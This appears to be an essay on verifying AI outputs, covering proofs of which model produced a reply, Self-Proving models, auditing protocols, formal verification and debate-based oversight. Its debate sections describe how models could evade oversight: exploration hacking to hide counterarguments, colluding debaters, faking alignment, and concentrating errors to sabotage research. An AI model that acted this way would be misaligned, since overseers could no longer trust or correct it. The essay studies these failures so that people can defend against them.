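Song's scheme needs large samples because it uses the Fiat–Shamir transform, in which a hash picks the blocks to check. A cheating provider can change an irrelevant detail and hash again until the checks miss every bad block. If half the blocks are bad, 105 random checks miss them all with probability 1/2¹⁰⁵. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds to about 1/2⁴¹. The scheme uses three groups of 105 checks, or 315 in total. Lowering the tolerated share of bad work from a half to a tenth raises that total to 2,073, and proving then takes about 6.6 times as much computation.

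A valid FlashProve proof also does not show how the reply was chosen or whether it is complete. Many services pick at random among a model's likely next tokens, and FlashProve does not check that choice. Solberg adds that if a provider cuts a reply short, what is left passes as a complete, shorter reply. The missing part might include a word such as "not" that changes the reply's meaning.

The fingerprint ties a reply to a set of weights, but someone still has to vouch that those weights belong to the advertised model. Ticong notes that clients who get the fingerprint only from the service they are checking cannot independently identify the model. Song cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, by Gong, Liu and Li, in which a provider commits to trivial weights inside a nominally huge network. The replies do come from the committed weights, but producing them takes very little computation. An outside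 evaluator could close much of this gap by testing the model behind a particular fingerprint, because clients could then check that they were getting the model that was tested.

A proof can certify that a particular model produced a reply, but not that the reply is true. Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026) mentions that a company could use FlashProve to certify that an AI system had approved its business plan. The proof would establish that the model produced the approval, but the plan could still be bad.

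### Whether one answer is correct

The auditor needs a different proof to establish that an answer is right. A model's average score is not enough, because if it answers 990 out of 1,000 questions correctly, she does not know which ten answers are wrong. In *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues propose Self-Proving models, which are trained to prove to a fixed verification program that each answer is correct.

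A verifier can check a model's claim about the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. For 1,071 and 462, a model answers 21 and also supplies the integers −3 and 7. The verifier confirms that 21 divides both numbers and that −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 also divides this sum, so it cannot be larger than 21. If the model had answered 7, which also divides both, it could not have supplied integers that make the sum 7, because every such sum is a multiple of 21. This proof takes one message, but other problems need several rounds of questions.

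The model has to learn to write the proof as well as the answer, and Amit and colleagues analyse two training methods. In one, Transcript Learning, the model learns from records of conversations in which the verifier accepted. This requires a supply of such records, which are easy to generate for greatest common divisors because Euclid's method for finding the divisor can also produce the extra pair of numbers.

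In the other method, Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, the model attempts an answer and a proof, the training program runs the verifier on them, and training makes the accepted attempts more likely. This method does not need a supply of finished records, but it works only if some attempts succeed. A model whose proofs all fail gets the same feedback whatever it tries, so it may need to start with Transcript Learning.

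The two guarantees cover different sets of inputs. Soundness holds on every input and for any model, including one that is badly trained, trained to deceive, or facing questions unlike any in its training data, because it is a property of the verifier, which training does not change. Completeness depends on what the model has learned. Amit and colleagues require only that, for an input drawn at random from a stated distribution, the model answers correctly and proves its answer with high probability. Because this guarantee is an average over inputs, the model may still fail every time on particular ones.

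Suppose a verifier accepts 900 of a Self-Proving model's 1,000 answers. The auditor can rely on those 900. The other 100 may include both wrong answers and right answers with faulty proofs, and she can't tell them apart without more work. If she switches from four-digit numbers to twenty-digit ones, the verifier may accept almost none of the answers, but the rejections will alert her to the problem. If an ordinary model that got 990 of the original 1,000 answers right began to fail on the longer numbers, she would have no rejections to alert her.

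A model trained to please a judge that makes mistakes may learn to exploit them, whether the judge is a person or a trained neural network. A fixed, sound verifier leaves almost nothing to exploit, so the model can win more acceptances mainly by proving more correct answers.

Interactive proofs require a precise definition of a correct answer, and nobody has one for a fair summary. They also do not force a model to reveal what it can do. A model could give a wrong answer, or a right answer with a useless proof, and the verifier would reject either without detecting that the model could have done better.

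### How a model performs over a population

When a model's answers don't come with proofs, the auditor can still estimate how often they are right, but she may have to grade many of them. To tell a model that scores 80% from one that scores 79%, using a test that errs only a few per cent of the time, she would have to grade roughly 25,000 answers. If each answer needs an expert to grade it, she would much prefer that the company that owns the model do the grading, but the company has an interest in the result.

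*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies protocols for this situation. A proof of proximity guarantees only that a claim is close to true, which lets the verifier look at a small part of the data. If a company claims a score of 80% and the auditor wants to catch a true score of 79% or less, the paper's simplest protocol could run as follows, with illustrative sample sizes.

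1. After the company has fixed its model, the auditor draws 100,000 questions at random and sends them over.
2. The company runs the model on all of them and returns a mark for each answer, right or wrong.
3. The auditor rejects the claim if fewer than 79,700 marks are "right".
4. Otherwise she picks 750 of the questions at random, puts them to the model and grades the answers herself. She rejects the claim if any of her marks differs from the company's.

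If the true score is 80%, the number of right answers will almost certainly be within a few hundred of 80,000, and an honest company passes about 99% of the time. If the true score is 79%, the model has about a 99% chance of getting at most 79,300 right. In that case, to reach the pass mark of 79,700, the company must mark at least 400 wrong answers as right, which is 0.4% of all answers. The probability that 750 random checks miss all of these false marks is about 5%. The auditor grades 750 answers instead of 25,000, and the company does the rest of the grading. She must not reveal which questions she will check until the company has submitted its marks, or it could mark only those honestly.

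Couteau and colleagues express the number of answers each party evaluates in terms of g, the gap between claims the verifier should accept and claims it should reject, which is 0.01 here. Ignoring constant factors, the prover evaluates 1/g² answers (10,000) and the verifier only 1/g (100). They prove that no protocol can reduce the verifier's evaluations below the order of 1/g. They also show that if the prover, too, examines only a small part of the data, no protocol of this kind can accept every true claim with certainty, because an honest company can always be unlucky with the questions.

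The protocol reduces the auditor's grading but not her data collection. She still has to sample on the order of 1/g² questions, and Couteau and colleagues prove that no amount of interaction avoids this when the score is well away from 0% and 100%. If a program generates the questions from random numbers that both parties can choose, the auditor needs to generate only about 1/g questions, but she learns about a synthetic population that may differ from the one she cares about.

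The company's graders and the auditor's will sometimes disagree in good faith, particularly about safety or cultural appropriateness. Step 4 above would then reject many honest companies, so Couteau and colleagues replace it with a test that allows for disagreement. The company states the total score of the sample, splits the sample in two and states the score of each half. The auditor checks that the two scores add up to the total and picks a half at random. They repeat this with the chosen half until one answer is left. The auditor then grades that answer and rejects the company with a probability equal to the difference between her score and the company's. The test penalises an honest company only as much as its graders differ from hers. A company that inflated the total has to place the excess somewhere among the answers, which raises its chance of rejection.

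This tolerance requires a larger gap and many more evaluations. If the two sets of graders disagree completely on 2% of answers and agree on the rest, the method works only when the gap exceeds twice the disagreement, or 4 percentage points. For a gap of 5 points, the auditor's evaluations rise from the order of 20 to the order of 500. For a gap of 3 points, the protocol gives no guarantee, even though 2% disagreement between graders would be unusually low for many subjective questions.

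Couteau and colleagues apply the approach to accuracy, fairness between groups, calibration, harmlessness, usefulness and average robustness. All of these are averages, so a model that behaves dangerously once in ten million conversations would pass any audit of this size, as would one that behaves dangerously only when it receives a secret password.

The guarantee also holds only if the model stays the same throughout the audit. If the company can identify the auditor's requests, it could answer them with a better model. A proof of which model produced each answer would prevent this. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* had already combined proofs of individual outputs into a certificate that a model with secret weights reached a stated score on a public dataset. In the random-checking protocol, the auditor would need such proofs only for the 750 answers she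 grades herself. For a multiple-choice exam with questions of about 1,000 tokens and single-token answers, generating these proofs at FlashProve's speed would take about two hours on one GPU, compared with eleven days for all 100,000 answers.

A certified score of 80% does not show whether a better model was possible, which is what the buyer in Shafer's example wants to know. If some model in the agreed class makes no errors, the buyer can measure the offered model's error and check whether it is near zero. Otherwise, the buyer doesn't know the lowest achievable error, and the seller has to prove that the model's error is within some margin ε of it.

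In the protocol that Shafer describes, the seller sends a simplified table of how the data are distributed. The buyer draws fresh examples and tests whether they fit the table. If they do, the buyer can use the table in place of the data to work out how well the best model in the class would do. Testing the table takes far fewer examples than learning from scratch. Learning takes on the order of d/ε² examples, where d measures how flexible the class of models is, while the test takes about √d/ε^2.5. With d at a million and ε at 0.1, that is 100 million examples for learning and about 316,000 for the test, again leaving out constant factors.

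A theorem by Saachi Mutreja and Shafer limits any further reduction by showing that, for every class of models, the buyer needs at least on the order of √d/ε² examples, or 100,000 in this case. The lower figure for the buyer also may not apply to a given seller, because the theorem behind it establishes only that such a protocol exists for some class of each flexibility d, which may not be the class the seller uses.

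### Whether code meets a specification

An error in the auditor's marking program would make every score suspect. To guard against this, she can use a formal proof that the program meets its specification, which requires no conversation or random questions. If the proof assistant that checks the proof, such as Lean, works correctly, a false statement cannot pass, whereas an interactive proof leaves a small chance that it will.

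Formal proof can expose errors that random testing misses. Sable works with the whole numbers below the prime 2,130,706,433. A programmer might write a function that adds two of these numbers and subtracts the prime whenever the sum is greater than the prime. When the sum equals the prime, the function wrongly returns the prime instead of 0. Two random inputs trigger this error about once in 2.1 billion attempts, so a million random tests would almost certainly miss it. But nobody could prove in Lean that the function returns the correct remainder for all inputs, because that statement is false. Changing "greater than" to "at least" makes the statement true and easy to prove.

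Writing such proofs used to take experts a very long time, and AI has begun to change this. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) describe how they verify cryptographic code already in use. Tools translate the code from the programming language Rust into Lean, and libraries of formal definitions supply the mathematical statements that the code should satisfy. Two AI systems, Aristotle and Aleph, then work on the proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, which the company applied to the messaging app Signal in November 2026, also produces a machine-checked proof with no interaction.

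The auditor does not have to trust the AI systems in such a pipeline, but she has to trust the translation from Rust into Lean, the Rust compiler, and the formal statements. The specification gap reappears in those statements, which people have to write or review. If the statement for the addition function covered only sums below the prime, the faulty version would satisfy it.

A proof that the functions encrypting a message are correct does not cover the screen that displays it, the phone's operating system or the backup copy on another server, unless someone has specified and verified those too. It may not even cover everything about the encryption functions. A proof of what a function returns does not limit how long the function takes, and an attacker can sometimes work out a secret key from the timing. Infobae reports that FlashProve has a similar weakness, because the time needed to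 generate a proof could leak information about the weights, and that Anthropic left this risk outside the scope of the current version.

One of FlashProve's two programs for checking proofs is an example of verified code. It is written in Lean, and Help Net Security reports that the team proved it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. It is slow, so clients would normally use the other program, which is written in C++ and has no such guarantee. The two agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence that the C++ program is correct, but this kind of testing would have missed the error in the addition function.

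The program that generates FlashProve's proofs has not been formally verified either. Soundness does not depend on this program, but a bug in it could make an honest provider's proofs fail or reveal information about the weights that the protocol was meant to hide.

Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Claude, Anthropic's own model, helped to optimise the software. The team wrote the formal statements so that people could audit them, and supplied an interactive viewer to help. Song reports 696 machine-checked declarations for FlashProve-Next, but says the link between the program that builds the proof's equations and the abstract equations in the theorems is among the parts not verified. A mistake in that link could let a false claim through, even though all 696 declarations would still be valid.

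## How does debate bring human judgement into a proof?

A proof assistant can check a marking program because someone can write down exactly what the program should return. Nobody can write such a specification for a legal contract, whose soundness depends on a lawyer's judgement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that misplaced commas in such documents have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Debate between two opposing provers is meant to apply the lawyer's judgement to the whole contract while consulting the lawyer very little.

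### A computation that consults a lawyer

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the task as a set of instructions in ordinary language. Some steps are mechanical, and others need a yes-or-no answer from an oracle. Here the oracle is the lawyer, but it could also be a search engine or a camera.

Suppose the contract has 300 clauses. The instructions might be to ask whether the lawyer would accept each clause and whether each pair of clauses conflicts, and to approve the contract if every clause is acceptable and no pair conflicts. That makes 300 questions about single clauses and 44,850 about pairs. At five minutes per question, answering them all would take the lawyer about 3,760 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work.

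The vague claim "this contract is sound" has now become the precise claim "these instructions, with this lawyer's answers, end in approval". A proof of the precise claim certifies the result that the lawyer's answers imply, even if some of those answers are wrong. It also misses any problem that appears only when three clauses combine, because the instructions include no questions about three clauses at once.

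The provers can consult the oracle too. Their access represents a trained model's ability to predict the lawyer's answers, which takes none of the lawyer's time. Only the verifier's questions go to a real person, so a good protocol has the verifier ask few of them.

### Why the classical theorem breaks

If the whole check were an ordinary program, a single prover could convince the overseer, because IP = PSPACE. But the proof of that theorem relies on sum-check, which needs a polynomial, and nobody has a formula for the lawyer's judgement from which to build one.

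If the polynomial were built from the lawyer's answers instead, the verifier would need too many answers to check the values a prover stated. Suppose each question were only two bits long, giving four possible questions: 00, 01, 10 and 11. At the point (5, 3), the simplest polynomial that matches the four answers equals 8 times the first answer, minus 12 times the second, minus 10 times the third, plus 15 times the fourth. The verifier would need all four answers to compute this value. With questions of 1,000 bits, about the length of a sentence, it would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ answers.

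Complexity theorists showed in the 1990s that IP = PSPACE fails when all parties can consult certain oracles, so a cleverer proof would not help. It fails with probability 1, for instance, if coin tosses determine the oracle's answers. The claim that the lawyer would dismiss every possible 100-letter objection to the contract suggests why. A computer that could consult the lawyer could decide this with little memory by trying the objections one at a time. But there are more than 10¹⁴¹ of them. If the lawyer would uphold just one, a verifier who tries a thousand at random will almost certainly miss it, and a prover defending the claim has no reason to mention it.

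A result relativises if it still holds when every party can consult the same oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) argue that results about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety, because the verifiers are people and nobody can write out a person's judgement as a circuit.

The institute's researchers offer this as a rule of thumb. It does not apply when the verifier is a fixed program, as with Self-Proving models. It is also strict, because it requires a protocol to work for any pattern of answers, whereas a real lawyer usually gives similar answers to similar questions. The general theorem fails, but that does not rule out one-prover protocols that cover fewer computations.

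### Adding an opponent

With a second prover, the verifier doesn't have to ask the lawyer about every possible 100-letter objection. The second prover wins if the claim fails, so it names an objection that the lawyer would uphold, and the verifier asks the lawyer about only that one. If the second prover cannot name such an objection, the claim stands.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI models to debate each other before a human judge. Two models, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which of them said the most useful true things, and one model's gain is the other's loss. Asked where to go on holiday, Alice might say Alaska and Bob might say Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only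 two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport or the express service, and only has to assess the last point once neither side can add to it.

A full comparison of Alaska and Bali would branch into beaches, temperatures, prices and much else. The debate follows a single branch, which the two models choose because each expects to win there. Irving and colleagues compare this with a Go game between two professionals, where an amateur who can only count the final score still learns something about which player is better. Their proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they have not proved and present as a question for experiments.

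"AI Safety via Debate" proves a theorem about an idealised version of debate, in which the judge is a polynomial-time program and the debaters play perfectly. Without help, such a judge can decide the problems in P, those a computer can solve in polynomial time. If one prover may supply a document for the judge to check, the class grows to NP. With two moves, Alice wins if she can make a statement that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies. Each further move adds another "there is a statement" or "for every reply" to this condition. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide everything in PSPACE. It cannot decide more, for the same reason that an ordinary interactive proof cannot, so DEBATE = PSPACE.

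Unlike IP = PSPACE, this result relativises, because the judge only has to evaluate the end of the debate. The proof still works if that evaluation includes asking a lawyer a question.

One of Irving and colleagues' examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes below 16, when there are really 6.

1. Alice has to split her total, and says that 4 of the primes are below 8 and 3 are from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second figure.
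2. Alice says that 1 of those 3 is from 8 to 11 and 2 are from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the range from 12 to 15.
3. Alice says that there is 1 prime in 12–13 and 1 in 14–15. Bob disputes the latter.
4. Alice says that 14 is not prime and 15 is. Bob disputes 15, and the judge finds that it equals 3 × 5.

The judge only does some additions and tests one number. Each round halves the range, so a debate about all the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰ would take 100 rounds.

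Debate gets this power by relying on the opponent, since a false claim fails only if the opponent attacks it well. Soundness in an ordinary interactive proof, by contrast, protects the verifier even if every prover is dishonest. Bob also has to know which half of each range contains the lie, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes below 2¹⁰⁰ takes on the order of 2⁵⁰ steps, or about 10¹⁵. Their theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

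### Asking about a single step

In doubly-efficient debate, the honest prover doesn't need unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require that it be able to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent whose computing power is unlimited. They also require that the verifier need only a fixed number of human answers, however long the computation is. The simplest form of the protocol has three steps.

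1. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step, including her prediction of the lawyer's answer to each question.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The verifier checks only that step, asking the lawyer if it involves a judgement. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

Imagine that clause 41 of the contract lets either party leave with 30 days' notice, while clause 187 forbids the client to leave during the first year. Alice writes out answers to all 45,150 questions and concludes that the contract passes. She has written "no conflict" for clauses 41 and 187, and Bob points to that line. The overseer shows the two clauses to the lawyer, who says they conflict. Bob wins, and training makes Alice less likely to produce such a draft again. The lawyer has spent five minutes instead of the two years it would have taken to answer every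 question.

If the contract does not pass, any transcript that ends in approval must contain a wrong step, since a correct transcript would end in rejection. Bob can find it by carrying out the instructions himself and comparing his results with Alice's. If Alice records the conflict truthfully but writes "no conflicts found" in her summary, the verifier can catch that without asking the lawyer. If the contract does pass, Alice can write a fully correct transcript, so Bob has no error to point to. The protocol needs no random questions and has no chance of error as long as the honest side plays properly.

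For a computation of T steps, the theorem gives the honest prover a running time of order T log T, not much more than the computation itself takes. The verifier's time grows with the length of one question multiplied by log T. This low figure depends on the verifier reading only selected parts of the transcript.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure how much the verifier has to read. Suppose a computation is a circuit of m simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob names one that he disputes. The verifier reads log₂ m bits to identify Bob's choice, then three more for the disputed result and its two inputs. For a trillion operations, the total is about 43 bits. They also prove that for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the verifier needs to read only on the order of log n bits, where n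 is the length of the input. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the verifier must read at least log₂ n bits. These provers again have unlimited computing power, and the count doesn't measure how hard a disputed step is for a person to judge.

### What the theorem assumes

The 2023 protocol saves time for the lawyer but not for the model, because Alice must still write out an argument that a patient person could check from beginning to end. Both provers must also predict the lawyer's answers accurately, since Bob will dispute the pair 41 and 187 only if he expects the lawyer to see a conflict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate the models' ability.

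The two provers must compete. If Bob wanted to help Alice, he could point to a correct line and let a flawed contract pass. Training discourages this by rewarding each prover only at the other's expense. Competition matters even more after training, because no lawyer takes part and users trust Alice's output unless Bob reports a flaw.

So far the lawyer has always given the same answer to the same question. Real people's answers vary, so the main theorem uses an oracle that gives each answer with some probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. At one step, Alice must decide whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. She predicts that a human rater would say yes with probability 3/4. If Bob disputes this, the verifier asks a number of raters, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 3/4.

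If Bob does not object, the review needs a definite answer before it can continue. Each model supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and keep the part after the decimal point. If the result is at most 0.75, the transcript records a yes. Neither model can influence the result if the other chooses its number at random.

Alice might still change the conclusion by misstating thousands of probabilities, each by too little for Bob to win a dispute over it. The theorem therefore requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final result changes by less than K times δ. The number of human answers the verifier needs grows with K².

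This condition is a serious obstacle for the contract. Suppose the lawyer would pass all 45,150 items with certainty. If the probability of passing each item fell by one in a million, the probability of passing all of them would fall by about 4.4 percentage points, some 44,000 times as much. K would therefore have to be about 45,000 and K² about two billion, so asking the lawyer every question would be less work. The theorem helps with computations whose result is less sensitive to each answer.

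Even when K is 1, the published protocol requires the verifier to estimate the disputed probability to within 1 in 600, which takes roughly 20 million human answers under the stated formula. A machine-checked version of the proof has different constants, and nobody seems to have tried to minimise them. The number of answers is "constant" only in the sense that it does not grow with the length of the computation. The honest side then wins with probability at least 3/5, which repetition can raise.

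### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Sometimes Alice cannot write out the whole argument. A model may reach a conclusion by shortcuts it learned in training, and spelling these out in steps a person can judge might take far too long. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024), in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, consider a case where the full argument would be as long as the model's entire training data.

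Debate can shorten an explanation by expanding only the part in dispute. Alice breaks her claim into a few subclaims, Bob picks one he thinks is false, and Alice breaks that one down. They repeat this until they reach a claim a person can judge. If Alice's reasoning takes a million steps, and each would take a million steps to explain to a person, the full explanation has a trillion steps. A debate that expands only one disputed step needs two million.

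This works only if Bob can tell which subclaim is false. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found in experiments with human debaters that he often cannot. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A quick test shows Bob that the number is not prime, so he knows that at least one range contains a factor. But the test does not find the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Bob has to guess a range, and Alice divides it into ten again. After a few rounds he will almost certainly be disputing a range that contains no factor, and he will lose.

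An argument like Alice's, with a flaw that neither side can locate, is called an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that a judge might learn to distrust this particular one, but they were more worried that they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. To build one, the debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts it, uses it to support the answer, and repeats the process. The argument soon rests on several false subclaims that each sound reasonable.

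The judge cannot reject every long argument whose author cannot vouch for each step, because honest and dishonest arguments of this kind can look the same. An expert may know the answer from experience but have to construct a long explanation for a layperson, without being sure that every step is right. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, one debater says that it is probably sound, and the other says that it must contain a flaw somewhere. Barnes and Christiano conclude that one can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a random search to find a flaw or robust enough to survive a few wrong steps.

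### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) respond by changing Bob's task from finding the flaw to estimating how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then has to find an error in his estimates.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the true answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward to the extent that his estimate favours her answer.
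2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and lists some subclaims that settle the question.
3. Bob states a probability for each subclaim.
4. The protocol works out what these probabilities imply for the original question. If they differ from Bob's first estimate in the direction that Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If they differ in the other direction, she loses.
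5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debate continues with that. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

Bob's score is always the opposite of Alice's. The stakes rise at least fourfold each round, so if Bob gives false estimates early on, he loses more when Alice exposes him than he gained before.

Suppose for simplicity that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor. Bob can give each range a 1 in 10 chance of containing it. Alice does not know where the factor is either, so she will probably choose a range without one, where Bob's estimate is off by only 1/10. If she divides that range in the same way, the next error will be about 1/100, so she gains very little. Alice therefore loses this debate when neither side can locate the flaw, whereas in the older protocol Bob lost.

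The new rule makes it harder for an honest Alice to win, because Bob can also express doubt about a true argument. The guarantee that she can win therefore holds only if the argument is stable, meaning that when the probability of each subclaim changes by less than a small amount ε, the probability of the conclusion changes by less than half of ε. Suppose a conclusion requires all ten of its subclaims to be true, and Bob gives each a probability of 99% when it is really certain. The conclusion's probability falls to about 90%, so the argument is unstable. If the conclusion requires only a majority of eleven such subclaims, its probability falls by less than one in a billion. The contract fails if a single item fails, so it again does not meet the condition.

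Stability matters for completeness but not for soundness. Without it, an honest Alice may be unable to establish a true claim, but a dishonest Alice still cannot expect to gain from a false one. Rejecting true claims is safer for an overseer than accepting false ones, although a protocol that rejects most true claims would not be much use.

An unstable argument can become stable if Alice supports each human judgement with several independent pieces of evidence and takes a majority vote. The protocol does not check that the evidence is independent. Five court rulings might appear to support a clause when four of them repeat an error from the first. The vote would then give false confidence, so this method makes safety, and not just usefulness, depend on the assumption that the evidence is independent. UK AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* lists how to establish independence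 in practice as an open problem.

The soundness theorem also leaves open whether ordinary training would produce a good enough estimator. It proves that a suitable Bob exists who needs only moderately more computation than Alice, if she lists few subclaims at a time. The bound on his size includes a factor of 2²ᵠ for q subclaims, which is about a million for ten. But the method for constructing him requires the true answers, which could take exponential time to find. UK AISI suspects that exponential time is unavoidable in general, and asks for natural assumptions under which a faster method would work.

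The guarantee applies to average scores in training, not to the verdict in each debate. If Alice can answer every subclaim and her arguments are stable, she answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 4ε at equilibrium, where neither model can do appreciably better by changing its strategy. The protocol also lacks some strengths of earlier ones. Bob cannot offer counterarguments, and nothing stops Alice from using "business day" in one sense in one subclaim and another elsewhere.

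### From correct verdicts to a safe system

Even a perfect debate protocol would only reward correct answers. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. UK AISI has sketched one that uses debate, for a model that does AI research inside a company. The model works in an offline data centre for about twelve hours at a time, sends back something like a research paper, and is then reset. The developers would have to defend four claims:

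- training has brought the debaters close to equilibrium;
- at equilibrium, the model makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases;
- the error rate stays that low after deployment;
- the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome with so few errors.

The first claim could fail through exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain winning strategies so that training will not reinforce them. Bob might never use a strong counterargument that he wants to hide. Alice's false answers would then keep winning, and the training scores might look as if both models had reached their best play. UK AISI suggests several ways to detect this, such as training Bob further against a fixed Alice to see whether her reward drops. It says nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking.

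For the second claim, UK AISI imagines an exhaustive process that explores every argument and counterargument and asks a human judge about each line. Debate has to reproduce the results of this process with far fewer resources, and obfuscated arguments and stability affect whether it can. The results also have to be true, which the theorems cannot guarantee because they take the judge's answers as given. Random mistakes should average out over training, but the model would learn to exploit a bias that most judges share. UK AISI expects good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure.

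The third claim relies on continuing to train the model with debate while it is in use, so that a model that behaved well only in training would soon be corrected. The fourth relies on low stakes. Suppose the model takes 1,000 actions in a run, makes one error per run on average, and would need 20 well-chosen errors to sabotage a piece of research. A typical run would then have too few errors for sabotage. But the model could have the same average if it made 20 errors in one run out of 20 and none in the rest, so the developers must also show that it cannot concentrate its errors in one run or coordinate them across several.

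If a single bad action could do unacceptable damage, correcting the model afterwards would be too late, and the third and fourth claims would fail. The developers would then need separate evidence that the model was not pretending to be aligned during training. UK AISI thinks some early work on automated alignment research could count as low-stakes, but that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably would not. It also says the argument is not strong with current techniques, even in the low-stakes case.

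## How reliable is the check when the verifier makes mistakes?

The debate theorems count the lawyer's answers as correct by definition, and the classical theorems assume a verifier that carries out every check perfectly. Real verifiers misread timetables and lose their place in calculations. The model that Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026 allows for such mistakes. In it, a person questions a language model about a fixed claim, and an honest exchange can still go wrong because the language model answers a fair question badly or the person misjudges the answer. An earlier version, in *Human-LLM Deliberation as an Interactive Zero-knowledge Proof Protocol* (Zhang and Sedoc, 2025), assumed an idealised "Effective Verifier", so neither guarantee depended on such mistakes.

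### How passed checks add up

Three numbers describe each check. The highest chance that a false claim passes when the person does the check correctly is q. If the person checks one randomly chosen requirement of a conference schedule with J requirements, q is 1 − 1/J. The lowest chance that the person does the check correctly is c, and the lowest chance that an honest model gives an adequate answer is a. In the worst case, every incorrect check lets a false claim through, so a false claim passes with probability at most p = 1 − c(1 − q).

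The person keeps an evidence score, which starts at 1.

1. She chooses a check and fixes its value of p before she hears the answer.
2. If the check fails, she rejects the claim.
3. If it passes, she multiplies her score by 1/p.
4. She accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest probability of accepting a false claim that she will tolerate. For a δ of 5%, the threshold is 20.
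5. If she runs out of time or energy first, she rejects the claim.

Questions with no known chance of exposing an error leave the score unchanged.

The soundness theorem bounds the probability of ever accepting a false claim by δ. When the claim is false, each check multiplies the score by 1/p with probability at most p and otherwise sets it to zero, so the expected score never rises above 1. If the score reached 20 more than one time in 20, the expected score would exceed 1. This argument holds however the model adapts its answers to earlier questions. As with the two-ball test, though, a score of 20 does not mean the claim is 95% likely to be true.

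The completeness theorem guarantees that the verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least (a × c)^n, where n is the number of checks she needs. If a and c are both 99% and she needs ten checks, this lower bound is about 82%. Completeness requires a model that gives adequate answers with probability at least a, whereas soundness holds even if the model is dishonest.

Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but it also gives the verifier another chance to wrongly reject a true one. The soundness target therefore sets a minimum number of checks, and the completeness target sets a maximum. In one of Zhang and colleagues' illustrations, any number from two to eleven meets both targets. For other tasks the minimum exceeds the maximum, so no number of checks works.

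### The schedule needs 332 checks

The conference schedule is such a task. Suppose it has ten sessions and 100 requirements, the organiser tolerates a 5% chance of accepting a schedule with a conflict, and she does each check correctly at least 90% of the time. If the schedule violates just one requirement, a random draw selects it 1 time in 100, so p is 1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991. Each passed check multiplies her score by about 1.009, so she needs 332 passed checks to reach 20. With a budget of 20 checks, she could never accept any schedule, even one without conflicts.

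If she draws only one question in five at random and uses the rest to pursue entries that look odd, the number of passes she needs rises to 1,663. Her suspicions may well be good, but nobody knows how often they would expose a conflict, so they add nothing to the score.

Even an organiser with time for 332 checks could reject a true claim by mistake. At 90% reliability, her guaranteed chance of getting through all of them without a slip is less than one in a trillion. To accept a sound schedule at least 80% of the time, she could make at most about one slip in 1,300 checks, assuming that the model always answers well. A real organiser who spotted a conflict would look again before rejecting the schedule. Both looks can be treated as one check, which raises c for true claims but takes more effort.

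Zhang and colleagues point out that if the organiser never made mistakes, she could settle the claim by checking each of the 100 requirements once. Random checks are far more useful in Freivalds's test for the product of two matrices, which catches a wrong product at least half the time.

### Five small checks against one exact check

Zhang and colleagues use that test to show that several weak checks can be safer than one perfect check. In their example, a language model gives a 20-by-20 table of numbers as the product of two others. The reviewer wants to accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and a correct one at least 90% of the time. She can use the same arithmetic tool and the same total effort for either method.

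| | Multiply the tables directly | Run Freivalds's test five times |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that correct execution misses an error | 0 | 1 in 32 |
| Chance of accepting a wrong product | Up to 6.2% | Up to 3.3% |
| Chance of accepting a correct product | At least 93.8% | At least 91.1% |
| Meets both targets? | No | Yes |

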